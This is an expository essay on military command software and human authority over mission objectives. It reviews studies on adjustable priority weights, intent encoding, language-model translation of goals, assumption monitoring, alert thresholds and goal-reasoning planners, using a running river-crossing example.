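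The one exception to the 0.05 weight was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero unless the operator selected it, so that the software would not plan an attack without permission.

Every participant flew two 20-minute missions. In one the orders stayed the same, and in the other they changed every five minutes. The experimenters called these orders rules of engagement, but most of them set objectives:

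| Minute | Orders in the changing mission |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cover as much area as possible; tracking is a low priority; destroy nothing |
| 5 | Search the two southern quadrants; second, track known targets; destroy nothing |
| 10 | Track all targets closely; second, save fuel; third, destroy hostile targets |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets |

Operators could not express the orders for minute 10 in either adjustable version. In the version that allowed one choice, they could select tracking, but this left fuel at 0.05 and attacks at zero. In the version that allowed several, they could tick all three, but these would then count equally, so the ranking would be lost.

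Mission performance did not differ significantly among the three groups in area searched, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The groups differed in situational awareness, or how well they knew what was going on. The experimenters measured this by asking questions over a chat window and by checking whether participants correctly relabeled unknown targets after receiving intelligence about them. Both groups that could change the priorities relabeled targets more accurately than the group with the fixed formula (p = 0.003 for several choices, 0.019 for one). The participants with several choices also answered the chat questions more accurately than either other group, although one of these differences was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p =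 0.057).

Clare and colleagues think the likely reason is that people who manage the software's goals stay more involved with the mission. If they are right, setting the priorities helps people understand what a decision depends on, which is the hardest part of effective authority to engineer. But the questions tested general knowledge of the mission, not whether participants understood how the weights affected the schedules.

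The extra control did not appear to add workload. Participants in all three groups were equally busy, according to both their own reports and the log of their actions. The experimenters timed responses at four points during the changing mission, and at two of them the participants with several choices reacted faster than those with the fixed formula. The participants with several choices also rated their own performance and confidence highest, but they were no more satisfied with the software's schedules than the other groups. One of them wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

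Participants who could choose only one priority at a time had the most uneven results. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders were only to find targets, they found more than either of the other groups. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, the thesis behind the paper, had expected adjustable weights to spare operators some of the mental steps in judging a schedule, because the software would already be working toward the same aim. This fits the early result, when the mission had one clear aim. When the orders contained several aims, participants had to keep switching, and they changed the priority an average of 28.3 times per mission, or about once every 42 seconds, compared with 12.4 times for those who could tick several boxes. Four of the ten complained in writing about the restriction.

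Three of those ten also destroyed a hostile target in the first ten minutes, when the orders forbade it. Nobody in the other groups did. According to the paper, the software would not have planned these attacks unless the operator had selected the destruction of hostile targets, and the operator also had to approve the launch. The experimenters could not tell whether inexperience, poor training or the design of the system was to blame. Whatever the cause, keeping the zero weight under the operator's control offered limited protection while the operator was changing settings every 42 seconds.

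Whenever the software found a schedule that scored at least 5 percent better than the current one under the weights then in force, a button turned green and flashed, and an alert sounded. In the minutes after new orders arrived, an operator who had not yet updated the weights could therefore have seen the button flash for schedules that served the old priorities.

The main limit of this experiment, for the question of who decides the objective, is that a simulated command center sent the new orders in plain words at fixed times. Participants had to translate the orders into settings, but they never had to notice for themselves that an objective was no longer worth pursuing, as the brigade commander must at hour 20. Participants in all groups also found 11 percent more targets in the changing mission than in the steady one. Clare and colleagues could not say whether the content of the new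 orders had helped or whether it was enough to be reminded of one's goals every five minutes. If a reminder is enough, a headquarters could get much of the benefit without giving anyone a panel for adjusting weights.

### When people's plans score worse

An earlier study by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues discuss, appears to be evidence against letting people adjust the weights. Six participants planned missions for several drones before takeoff, with up to 15 minutes for the whole process. In some versions of the software, they could adjust the weights on total target value, risk, the share of available missiles used, distance and mission time. Their instructions encouraged them to maximize target value and minimize time.

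A version in which participants could not change the formula produced the best plans, measured by value and time. But participants gave their highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control, found it more intuitive to adjust the weights, and trusted its solutions more.

In discussions afterward, though, the participants said that they had set their own tolerance for risk and had considered more than value and time. Suppose one plan destroys targets worth 100 points with a 10 percent chance of losing an aircraft, and another destroys targets worth 95 points with a 2 percent chance. Choosing the second plan is sensible but earns a lower score, because the score omits risk. The lower scores may therefore show only that the participants and the experimenters were judging plans by different criteria. Thomer (2007), one of the experimenters, argued in a thesis on such tools that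 human objectives are often difficult to build into a model when the problem keeps changing. Thomer wrote that the purpose of letting people steer an algorithm is to reach solutions that match their own objectives, and the participants may have done that.

A commander might be less pleased, because some participants replaced the stated objective with one they preferred and told no one. If the commander had wanted speed badly enough to accept the loss of a drone, the cautious plan would have defeated the purpose, and the commander would have found out only from the result. But the cautious plan was the right one if the commander had assumed that nobody would waste aircraft. Neither the scores nor the weights show which case applies. An operator could make the difference clear by reporting the change with a message such as "I have given risk a higher weight than you asked for, which lowers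 the target value by about 5 points."

The study had six participants, so it can illustrate the problem but cannot show how common it is. It was also limited to planning before a mission, when people had minutes to reconsider.

### Moving goals instead of adjusting weights

Showing people weights at all may be a mistake. In *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, Cox and Zhang (2007) compared two ways of presenting planning to users of planning software. The usual way presents it as search, which is how most planning software works. The software can work forward from the present situation, trying actions whose preconditions already hold, or backward from the goal, looking for an action that would achieve it and then for one that would make that action possible. A user who takes part has to follow this process and help choose the branches.

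In the alternative version, the user sees goals on a picture of the situation and moves them. Cox and Zhang describe users assigning resources to particular goals and adjusting the goals along various dimensions until they are in balance with the resources available. At the crossing, this could mean shortening "hold for 48 hours" to 30 hours, or weakening "hold the bridge" to "keep the enemy off the bridge", which a smaller force could do with artillery. The software may still search for a plan, but the user does not need to know how. Cox and Zhang tested people with both versions, and many did better when they worked with goals.

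The result applies to "many" people, though perhaps not all, and agrees with the observation by Hanson and colleagues that people think about drone missions in terms of goals. It also suggests an easy improvement to a command system, which is to express objectives as goals like "hold for 30 hours", which an officer can understand at a glance, instead of weights like 0.05, which are hard to interpret.

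However, making goals easy to change weakens the authority of those who set them. In the search version, the software produces no plan if the brigade cannot achieve the objective, so the commander has to go back to the division and explain. In the goal version, the commander can shorten the 48 hours set by the division to 30 and get a workable plan in seconds, but the division's staff may have timed another unit's march around the 48 hours. Such an interface would need to show who owns each goal and let the brigade test changes to the division's goals without adopting them.

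### Encoding intent before the operation

Annett and Giordano doubt that an operator will have enough time to adjust priorities during a mission. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026) gives the fullest account of their proposal, which they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. They argue that a person who approves only the final strike comes in too late, because the software has already positioned forces and chosen priorities, and that approving every intermediate step would be too slow. They conclude that people should build the commander's intent into the software in advance, as constraints and weighting functions that operate continuously.

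The proposal borrows its mathematics from signal processing. A function A(f) represents the software's behavior as a spectrum of frequencies. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, policy and long-term objectives. High frequencies stand for quick reactions to local conditions. A second function, W(f), contains the commander's priorities and tolerance for risk, and applying it to A(f) gives the resulting behavior, S(f). W(f) works like a stereo equalizer, which turns some pitches up and others down. The low frequencies pass through unchanged to keep the mission steady, while the software damps or boosts the high ones depending on context.

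So far this is a metaphor written in mathematical notation. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of an intent, and they give no worked example. The article's text defines S(f) as the system's actual behavior, but the caption to its diagram defines it as supervisory constraints. Annett and Giordano are developing a version that uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to represent degrees of control between human and machine. *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) applies the idea to the Army's planning process and defines roles for commanders, staffs and software at each stage.

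There are reasons to set priorities in advance that don't depend on the mathematics. People who set them beforehand have more time to think, as van Diggelen and colleagues noted of advance instructions in general. Armies already work this way to some extent, because every order fixes a judgment before all the facts are known. Encoding priorities in advance also suits rules that should hold under pressure. A commander who forbids artillery fire into the town does so partly to remove the temptation to fire later.

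Objectives are harder, because whoever encodes one has to judge its value before knowing what will happen. Suppose the brigade's staff encodes "hold the crossing" as a long-term objective. The filter would preserve it as a low frequency, but may damp sudden news such as a report that the column has turned north. The system would then be less likely than an ordinary planner to drop the lapsed task. If the staff instead encodes "relieve the garrison" as the lasting objective, the software can treat the crossing as a means and drop it when the column turns. That is closer to what the division wants, but the software would then decide whether to abandon a task, a decision that had belonged to the division. Much of the brigade's conduct would depend on which phrase someone entered before the operation began.

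In an April 2026 essay, Annett and Giordano recognize part of this difficulty, writing that when actions unfold within pre-set constraints, "human influence is reduced at the moment it matters most." As safeguards, they propose transparent outputs, auditable decision logs, and mandatory human checkpoints when events cross defined escalation thresholds. But someone has to define those thresholds in advance too. A threshold written for enemy action would not stop the system when a friendly column changes its route, because that is not an escalation.

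The proposal also divides the work among several people. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), system architects encode the underlying logic, commanders define mission parameters and ethical boundaries, and supervisors in the field can override the result. The commander may specify that the division must remain able to fight, but the architect has probably already decided whether the software measures this by counting vehicles, people or ammunition. Annett and Giordano concede that current systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent", so people would have to make every such choice explicit.

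### Turning written intent into goals with language models

Language models might take over some of that translation. The commander would write a paragraph as usual, a language model would turn it into formal goals, and separate planning software would find a plan. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of this research, favors this arrangement over having a language model produce the plan, because people can verify what conventional planning software does. The survey lists as an open question how language models can ensure that the formal version matches what the human wanted.

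Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, measured how often large language models correctly translate goals from ordinary English into PDDL. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for planning problems. A domain file defines the kinds of object, fact and action that exist, and a problem file gives the starting situation and the goal. The goal is a list of conditions, for example that a player has built a certain tank and has at least 1,000 resources left. The researchers work for a company that uses planning software to test video games. Their colleagues wrote 90 goals for eight domains, and more than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL or seen the domain files.

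The experimenters chose the set of 90 goals so that the domains could express only 45 of them. Any of the other 45 might refer to something for which the domain has no term, or be too ambiguous. For those goals, the correct response was to explain that no translation was possible. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic handled between 92 and 96 percent of all 90 goals correctly.

Most of the mistakes that matter for command were false positives, in which a model returned a formal goal for an aim that the domain could not express. Each model made this mistake on two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals (about 4 to 9 percent). An earlier prompt produced many more false positives, which the researchers reduced by adding examples of why a goal might be impossible to translate. They did not check the quality of the models' explanations for refusing.

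A false positive would be hard to catch in a headquarters. Suppose the brigade's domain has terms for positions and supplies but none for fighting strength, and the commander asks for a plan that leaves the division able to fight. A model might return a goal under which every battalion has fuel and ammunition. The planning software would then find a correct plan for that goal, but the plan might leave battalions fully supplied and exhausted. All six models date from 2025, and their successors probably make fewer errors of this kind. Even a more capable model cannot express "able to fight" in a notation that has no term for it, so it can only report the gap more reliably.

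An intent may also leave out how to weigh conflicting goals. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes data center operators who ask for things like a smaller carbon footprint without specifying which constraint should take priority in a conflict, or how much of a secondary objective they would sacrifice. It has language models fill the gap by turning such requests into structured objectives, and also explain afterward which trade-offs the system made and which alternatives it rejected. That may be a reasonable convenience for a data center, but in the brigade's case, a model that supplied the missing number would be deciding how many casualties to accept for the bridge.

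*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for planning how one spacecraft approaches another, instructs its language model to extract only what the operator stated and not to fill in the rest of the mission. It puts priorities and hard constraints in separate fields and leaves whatever the operator omitted visibly unspecified. This suits military objectives better than having the software fill the gaps, because an empty field shows the commander that there is still a decision to make. But it takes more of the commander's time, and a tired staff facing a long form full of blanks might accept whatever default the software offers.

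A headquarters could also check whether the encoded objective matches the commander's intent by looking at which plans it accepts, much as commanders have subordinates explain their plans to catch a misunderstanding of the order. Before the operation, the software could show the commander one plan with a 91 percent chance of keeping the crossing open and 200 expected casualties, and another with an 85 percent chance and 60 expected casualties. The 90 percent cutoff rules out the second plan. If the commander would choose that plan, the cutoff is wrong, and the staff can change it before anyone relies on the ranking.

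## Highlighting changes in the environment

An objective that the staff has encoded correctly can still stop serving its purpose once the operation is under way. At hour 20 of the river crossing, the evidence of this appears first in the brigade's software. If the software has an environmental-change display, it shows the change and the part of the plan affected, without recommending any action.

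### Three grades of display

Messages on such a display differ in how much of the reasoning they leave to the commander.

| Grade | Message at hour 20 | What the software needs | What the commander still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw change | "The column has turned north" | Position reports, and a list of the units the plan mentions | That the plan relied on the column coming here, that the task has lost its purpose, and what to do |
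| Change tied to the plan | "Assumption 3 has failed" | The planning assumptions, each linked to data | That the task has lost its purpose, and what to do |
| Change tied to the purpose | "Nothing now needs this crossing" | The purpose of the task, and every other use for the crossing | What to do |

A military column's symbol moving across a map is ordinary map data, and on its own it barely fits the definition of an environmental-change display. It becomes one when the software highlights the column because the plan mentions it.

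Each grade leaves the commander one fewer inference to make and comes closer to a proposal. "Nothing now needs this crossing" is still a report, but an officer who is losing soldiers to hold the bank will probably read it as advice to leave. It is also the message most likely to be wrong, because the division may still want the crossing for a purpose that isn't in the software's records. "No unit in the current plan is due to use this crossing" would be safer, because the software can check it and the wording leaves room for other reasons to stay.

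Some existing tools relate changes in the environment to the plan, but more narrowly. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022) describes the U.S. Army's Automated Planning Framework, which compares a mission's planned progress with its actual progress. At the crossing, it would show the brigade as on schedule. Joint Staff J7's *Commander’s Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a paper by trainers who observe American joint headquarters, distinguishes "Are we doing things right?" from "Are we doing the right things?" Progress tracking helps answer the first question, but the brigade's problem concerns the second.

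### Critical information requirements and decision points

Headquarters had a procedure for choosing which changes deserve a commander's attention long before software could help. A commander's critical information requirement is information that the commander has identified as critical to a timely decision. The two kinds are priority intelligence requirements, which cover the enemy and the surroundings, and friendly force information requirements, which cover the commander's own side. Staff officers suggest both kinds and the commander approves them.

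The column's route is friendly force information. Bolton and Prescott (2024), in *Commander's Critical Information Requirements*, find that American joint doctrine describes intelligence requirements well enough but pays minimal attention to friendly force information requirements and how they connect to decisions. The change of route that undoes the brigade's purpose is therefore the kind of information the doctrine covers less well.

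A decision point is an event or place at which a commander expects to have to decide something. It shows that a decision is due and when, without dictating what the decision should be, as Byerly, in *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units*, points out. Bolton and Prescott advise staffs to start from the decisions they expect and work backward to the information each one needs. The result is a matrix in which "if" introduces the intelligence, "and" the friendly information, and "then" the decision. The brigade's staff might have written this entry before the operation:

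- **If** the enemy is not preparing to cross here within 12 hours,
- **and** the relief column is no longer coming this way, and the brigade has the fuel to move,
- **then** the brigade commander asks the division for a new task.

The entry ends with a request because the task belongs to the division. When a decision exceeds the commander's authority, Bolton and Prescott have the staff alert the higher headquarters once the conditions are met. They also leave the timing of any decision to the commander's judgment, whatever the matrix shows.

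The Joint Staff paper includes a status board for such a matrix. The board marks each condition as achieved, partially achieved, not achieved or not assessed, and ends with the words "Then Consider Action #1." When the action is to give up an objective, this comes very close to an objective-change proposal. The commander stays in charge because they approved the conditions and the action together, with time to think, and the board only shows that the conditions now hold.

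A matrix can cover only the decisions that someone foresaw. Joint Staff J7 considers requirements based purely on decision points too narrow for higher headquarters, where staffs cannot predict every decision and much of the information behind the major ones comes from conversations and longer assessments. Bolton and Prescott complain of the opposite fault, that staffs write requirements unconnected to any decision. Both criticisms may be fair. A short list tied to expected decisions is easy to watch, but it would omit the column's turn if nobody expected it. A broad assessment could show that the crossing is no longer useful, but if the staff holds one only once a day, most of the brigade's remaining 28 hours could pass first.

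The list can also go out of date. *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* (Salerno, 2025) describes, from inside the planning staff, how this happened to the U.S. 1st Armored Division in an exercise. The division planned to win by speed, but a difficult river crossing slowed it down and gave the enemy time to set up long-range artillery and air defenses. The division switched to a slower method, using its artillery against the air defenses so that its aircraft could destroy the enemy's guns and open the way for ground forces. But it kept its original list of friendly information requirements until after a review halfway through the exercise, when it had already crossed both rivers. The staff had been assessing the operation every day without deliberately re-examining the plan's assumptions, which Salerno says created a blind spot.

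Software working from that list would have kept highlighting whatever affected the division's speed. When the staff did write new requirements, they prioritized problems that would affect the artillery and aviation brigades. This is one division's experience, but the U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* reports, based on several such exercises, that staffs often fail to provide the information their commanders need for decisions.

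### Assumptions and signposts

Another way to build the list is to start from what the plan takes for granted. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out a method that the research institute RAND developed for the U.S. Army. It has five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions behind a plan.
2. Find the ones that are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers.
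3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption's vulnerability is changing.
4. Define shaping actions, which help to prevent an assumption from failing, or to bring the failure about if that would be welcome.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case the assumption fails anyway.

An assumption counts as important if its failure would lead to significant changes in the plan. Officers who test assumption 3 by asking whether they could still hold the crossing if the column went elsewhere will answer yes and leave it off the list. They will include it only if they ask whether they would still want to hold the crossing.

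The most important assumptions may be ones that nobody has written down. Dewar and colleagues worked with the developers of a future Army doctrine and agreed on 23 assumptions behind it, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the examples they print, they consider only the implicit ones arguably important. One of these was that American long-range weapons would be effective. Finding the implicit assumptions took interviews and close reading, and a program that extracts assumptions from written orders would probably miss them.

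A good signpost must be unambiguous and genuine. Dewar and colleagues found the first requirement harder to satisfy. They considered the possibility that the United Nations would replace the United States as the world's policeman, and concluded that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would not be conclusive. Each intervention would add corroborating evidence, but someone would have to judge when there was enough. Position reports from a column are also ambiguous, because the lead vehicles may turn north to avoid a blocked road and rejoin the planned route an hour later. An order diverting the column is much clearer evidence, provided the enemy has not forged it.

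A signpost must also come early enough to be useful. Suppose the brigade needs six hours to leave the crossing safely, and the column will need the brigade's protection farther north in eight. If the software alerts the commander at the first reports, the commander has two hours to consult the division. If it waits three hours for confirmation, the brigade can no longer arrive in time.

Dewar and colleagues designed the method for long-range planning, in this case 25 to 30 years ahead, and say it is most useful near the top of an organization. The original work involved a panel of experts and a three-day workshop, while a brigade's staff would have only hours. The staff could still manage a reduced version with five or six assumptions and one signpost for each.

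### Monitoring the reasons for a plan

Software that has made a plan can automatically list what to watch, since it has a record of why it made each choice. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) developed this idea for a planning program called Prodigy in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*. Their program watches only the facts on which its planning choices depended, because watching every fact in the world would be impractical. They focused on changes that happen during planning, which can take days for a large military operation.

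The program repeats this cycle:

1. Stop if the goal is already true.
2. List the conditions that the plan still has to bring about, and the actions that are possible now.
3. Either choose one of those conditions, compare the actions that could achieve it, add the best one to the plan, and create monitors for the facts that influenced the choice;
4. or carry out one of the possible actions in the program's model of the world, and update the model.
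5. Check whether any monitored fact has changed. If so, consider changing the plan, then return to step 1.

The most original part is that the program also monitors the options it rejected. Suppose the division's software is planning how to relieve the garrison. It can send the column over the brigade's crossing or over another one farther north, and it picks the brigade's because the enemy holds the northern road. It would then create monitors like these:

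| Fact that the software watches | Change | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The road to the brigade's crossing is open | It closes | Add a step to reopen it, or switch routes |
| The enemy cannot reach the brigade's bank, which the plan has to ensure | This becomes true without any action | Cut the steps meant to ensure it |
| The river is below flood level, which nobody can control | It floods | Switch routes |
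| Every unit in the relief force has transport | Another unit joins the force | Add transport for it |
| The enemy holds the northern road (the reason for rejecting that route) | The enemy leaves | Consider switching routes |

Only the last row concerns the rejected option. An ordinary progress display would omit it because the original plan still works. But the enemy's departure from the northern road might lead a headquarters to divert the column, and with this row the division would learn of the departure before anyone gave that order.

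Veloso and colleagues tested the program mainly on artificial problems, with plans of up to 30 steps. In one test, they made new facts true during planning, which allowed a shorter plan. With monitors, the program detected the change and finished sooner, saving more time when the change came early. In another test, they removed a condition that the plan needed and no action could restore. The program produced a faulty plan without monitors but switched to a working one with them. The tests show that the method is feasible, but they used few monitors, and Veloso and colleagues expected the overhead of monitoring to become more of a problem as the number grew.

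They left one stage, deciding whether a change justifies altering the plan, for later work. In a command system, the commander could make that decision. The software would create the monitors, report any change together with the choice it affects, and wait for the commander's decision.

A more serious difficulty for objectives is that the program records reasons for everything in the plan except the top-level goal, which it receives from outside. In one military example from Veloso and colleagues, the goal is to make a river impassable. When the program detects another bridge that troops could use, it adds destroying that bridge to the plan, and when a bridge is disabled, it drops the steps aimed at that bridge. But it has no monitor to detect that the river no longer needs to be impassable.

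The brigade has the same problem. If its software starts from "hold the crossing", that goal has no recorded reason, and no monitor will watch the column. The division's software starts from "relieve the garrison", so it records the reason for holding the crossing. The division could send its monitors down with the order, as doctrine already has it send the purpose with the task.

Dannenhauer and Cox later adapted plan monitoring to detect changes that affect goals as well as plans. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) bases monitors on an explanation of the surprising event that led the software to form a goal. This approach comes from goal reasoning, in which software can form and drop its own goals. A brigade's goal comes from an order, so the equivalent explanation would be the purpose in that order, if someone has entered it into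 the software.

### False alarms

Suppose the brigade's system registers 200 changes a day, of which two are relevant to the objective. The software highlights 95 percent of the relevant changes and, by mistake, 5 percent of the irrelevant ones. On an average day it highlights 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 relevant changes and 0.05 × 198 = 9.9 irrelevant ones, so only 16 percent of its roughly 12 alerts are relevant. The software is accurate by most standards, but most of its alerts are mistaken because irrelevant changes far outnumber relevant ones.

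The staff can set a stricter threshold, so that the software needs stronger evidence before it raises an alert. *Decision Support Systems for Command and Control* (Cardenas, 1997) lists a similar measure of command systems called sensitivity, which is how far conditions depart from the norm before the system triggers a response. The table shows the rates at four thresholds, calculated from a standard model in which the software scores every change and the scores of relevant and irrelevant changes form two bell curves of equal width.

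| Relevant changes detected | Irrelevant changes highlighted | Alerts per day | Share of alerts that matter | Relevant changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 17% | 36 | 6% | 1 in 50 days |
| 95% | 5% | 12 | 16% | 1 in 10 days |
| 83% | 1% | 3.6 | 46% | 1 in 3 days |
| 58% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 85% | 5 in 6 days |

A stricter setting that lowers detection from 95 to 83 percent spares the staff about eight false alarms a day but misses about one more change every four days. It is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than about 33 false alarms. If each false alarm takes two minutes to dismiss, 33 of them take just over an hour of staff time, and holding a useless bridge under fire surely does more harm than that. This comparison favors the looser setting, assuming that a tired officer reads the thirtieth alert as carefully as the first. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much effort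 the headquarters will put into avoiding the pursuit of a lapsed objective, so the commander ought to know about that decision.

A better solution is to filter the changes before applying the threshold. If monitors based on the plan's reasons excluded 180 of the 200 changes and kept both relevant ones, the same software would produce 1.9 correct alerts and 0.9 false ones. Two thirds of the alerts would matter, and the software would miss no more relevant changes than before. However, if the reason for an objective is missing from the records, the monitors will exclude the change that matters, and adjusting the threshold will not recover it.

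An alert can also be accurate but premature. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the example of a traffic jam on a road that a traveler will not reach for several hours. The jam makes the current plan infeasible, but it may clear in time. The brigade's display could show how long the commander can wait before losing the chance to respond, which would help more than a warning color alone.

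### Whether the commander still draws the conclusion

The main argument for highlighting is that a person should decide whether to change an objective, and highlighting leaves that decision to them. The decision requires facts about the situation and a judgment about what is worth pursuing. The display supplies only facts, so a person has to make the judgment. That person will also have seen at least one of the facts behind the decision, whereas someone can approve a proposed change without looking at the facts behind it. In *Fighting with Data*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) describes a similar division of labor, in which commanders and staffs spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it.

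Software that picks 12 changes out of 200 needs a standard of relevance, and any such standard assumes a view of the objective. A column's route matters little if the brigade's objective is to hold a riverbank, but it may be the most important report of the day if the objective is to relieve a garrison. A designer who chose the standard would therefore decide part of the brigade's objective before the commander had drawn any conclusion.

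Defenders of highlighting can reply that the view may be the commander's own. Intelligence staff usually draft the priority requirements, but these belong to the commander, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article quotes General Joseph Dunford as saying that many so-called intelligence failures could be called leadership failures, and asking whether the commander had posed the right questions. Dewar and colleagues apply the same principle to assumptions. Planners may identify them freely, but leaders should make or take part in any decision to leave an important one off the list. An officer can also check a list of watched facts more easily than the weights in a formula.

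This is a good reply when the commander actually chose the list and keeps it current. It is much weaker when the software generates hundreds of monitors from its own record, or when a new commander inherits the list. Checking a random sample of the unhighlighted changes would not help much. With 95 percent detection, the software misses one relevant change every ten days, and an officer who read ten of the 188 unhighlighted changes each day would find a missed one about twice a year. It would be quicker to start from the purpose and ask once a shift where the column is.

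A high detection rate does not answer the objection either, because testers measure detection against a list of what counts as relevant. Pfaff argues that reliability, transparency and past performance are not enough to evaluate such systems, and proposes judging whether a system fits its environment well enough to support sound judgment. The framework's three parts are representational, inferential and adaptive fit. At the crossing, representational fit might mean that the software has a record of the crossing's purpose. Inferential fit might mean that it correctly connects the column's turn with assumption 3. Adaptive fit might mean that it watches different facts once the division's plan has changed. On this reading, the 1st Armored Division's list had lost its adaptive fit because the conditions it described, though real, belonged to a plan the division had stopped following.

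The other objection is that the commander may see the right fact and still not act on it. People under pressure often carry on with a plan after the reason for it has gone, which aviation researchers call a plan continuation error. In the typical case, a crew continues its approach to land in worsening weather, even though it can see the conditions that should make it turn away. These cues tend to arrive gradually, while the crew is busy flying the approach. A brigade under attack is also busy, and it is succeeding at its task.

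Bolton and Prescott report something similar in military headquarters, which they say keep fighting from their original plan when circumstances change. They blame poor use of information requirements more than commanders' psychology. If they are right, better highlighting would solve much of the problem. But a commander may instead follow the aviation pattern and read "assumption 3 has failed", acknowledge it and continue to hold the bridge. The experiments with status displays discussed later are relevant to how people use such information.

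Commanders are sometimes right to keep to a plan. A headquarters that rewrote its plan after every alert would exhaust its troops and confuse neighboring units, and Veloso and colleagues designed their monitors partly to keep plans stable. The commander needs a prompt to reconsider, which the display can provide without recommending a withdrawal. It could show the recorded purpose next to the change: "Purpose of this task: let the relief column pass. The column is now using another crossing." It could also keep the message open until the commander contacts the division or records a reason for staying.

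The matrix of decision points gives stronger protection where the staff has foreseen the change. A commander who agreed before the operation to call the division if the column turned away only has to notice at hour 20 that it has. If nobody foresaw the change, the best remedy is probably a message tied to the purpose, since a commander too busy to work out what a failed assumption means may still understand that no unit is coming. But that message contains most of the conclusion, and a commander with no time to work out that conclusion will also have little time to check it.

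## Proposing a change of objective

If a designer expects commanders to be too busy to work out what a failed assumption means, they can have the software work it out and suggest a change to the objective, such as "Recommend giving up the crossing and moving north." There are several other kinds of objective-change proposal, and some need far more knowledge than others.

### Kinds of proposal

| Kind | Proposal at hour 20 | What the software would have to get right |
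|---|---|---|
| Ask higher headquarters | "Ask the division whether it still needs the crossing" | That the reason for the task is in doubt |
| Drop | "Stop holding the crossing" | That no other unit or plan depends on it |
| Replace | "Leave the crossing and guard the northern road" | That nothing depends on the crossing, and that the road is the best use of the brigade |
| Weaken | "Hold for 30 hours instead of 48" | How much less would still serve the division |
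| Reorder | "Put the brigade's strength ahead of the crossing" | How the division values one against the other |
| Add | "Guard the northern road as well" | That the brigade has troops to spare |

Asking the division requires the least knowledge and changes nothing by itself, so it suits a task that belongs to the division. Adding a goal for the road can weaken the brigade's hold on the crossing if the troops come from the riverbank. This is easy to miss because the proposal drops none of the brigade's existing goals and doesn't include the effect on the crossing.

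A proposal for a new course of action does not change the objective. Moving the artillery to a better ridge changes how the brigade holds the crossing, but the division's order needs no revision. Officers can test a proposal by imagining that the brigade has carried it out and then rereading the order. If the brigade could still achieve the task, the purpose and the end state, the proposal changes only the method.

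Some proposals are harder to classify. Suppose the software recommends blowing up the bridge and pulling back before the column turns away. The division wanted a column to pass, so demolition would defeat its purpose. If the division had wanted only to keep the enemy on the far bank, demolition would do the same job with less effort. Software that encodes the task as "no enemy unit crosses before hour 48" would score demolition highly and list it among the ordinary courses of action. A staff could treat every doubtful case as a change of objective, which would sometimes mean making an unnecessary radio call.

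### How software forms a new goal

Most planning software has to keep the goal it receives, but software built for goal reasoning does not. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes a cycle that researchers at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory used to control uncrewed vehicles:

1. Expect. The planner produces a plan, along with the state of the world it expects after each action.
2. Detect. The software compares incoming observations with those expectations and flags any discrepancy.
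3. Explain. It generates a hypothesis about what caused the discrepancy.
4. Form a goal. It uses the discrepancy and the explanation to produce a goal that responds to them.
5. Choose. It adds the new goal to a list of pending ones and selects which to pursue next.

The researchers tried this on a small underwater vehicle with orders to survey an area and return. During the survey, a simulated surface vessel approached. The software registered engine noise alone as a discrepancy, but attributed it to a nearby vessel and formed no new goal. When the vessel also sent out sonar pings, the software inferred that it was hostile and formed a high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point. Once the pinging stopped, the vehicle resumed its survey. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in Chesapeake Bay.

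These results show that the cycle works, but the researchers had decided beforehand that retreat was the right response to pings. The software was applying their judgment, much as a staff applies a matrix of decision points. The trials also did not include a survey that had become pointless. Aha argues for letting software change its own goals mainly when the operator is out of reach some of the time, as with a vehicle underwater for weeks. The brigade commander is at the screen, so the software can stop after forming a goal and leave the choice to a person.

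At the crossing, the main difficulty is explaining the discrepancy. Suppose the software expects the relief column to approach the river but detects it moving north. If the column is going around a blocked road, the brigade needs no new goal. If a higher headquarters has diverted it, the brigade should ask the division about its task. If the column is escaping an ambush, it may need the brigade's help at once. If the proposal leaves out the software's explanation, the brigade can't see the step most likely to be wrong.

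Aha also summarizes a formal model by Michael Cox, one of the researchers behind the rationale-based monitors. A function β takes the current state of the world *s* and the current goal *g*, and returns a goal *g′*, which may be the same one:

β(*s*, *g*) → *g′*

The software gets from *g* to *g′* by applying one or more goal transformations, written δ. One available transformation leaves the goal unchanged. Suppose the brigade has lost a battalion and can no longer hold the bridge for 48 hours. Let δ₁ shorten the period to 30 hours and δ₂ weaken the goal to keeping the enemy off the bridge. A user of Cox and Zhang's software could make both changes by hand. Then δ₂(δ₁(*g*)) is "keep the enemy off the bridge for 30 hours", which is similar to the original goal and achievable.

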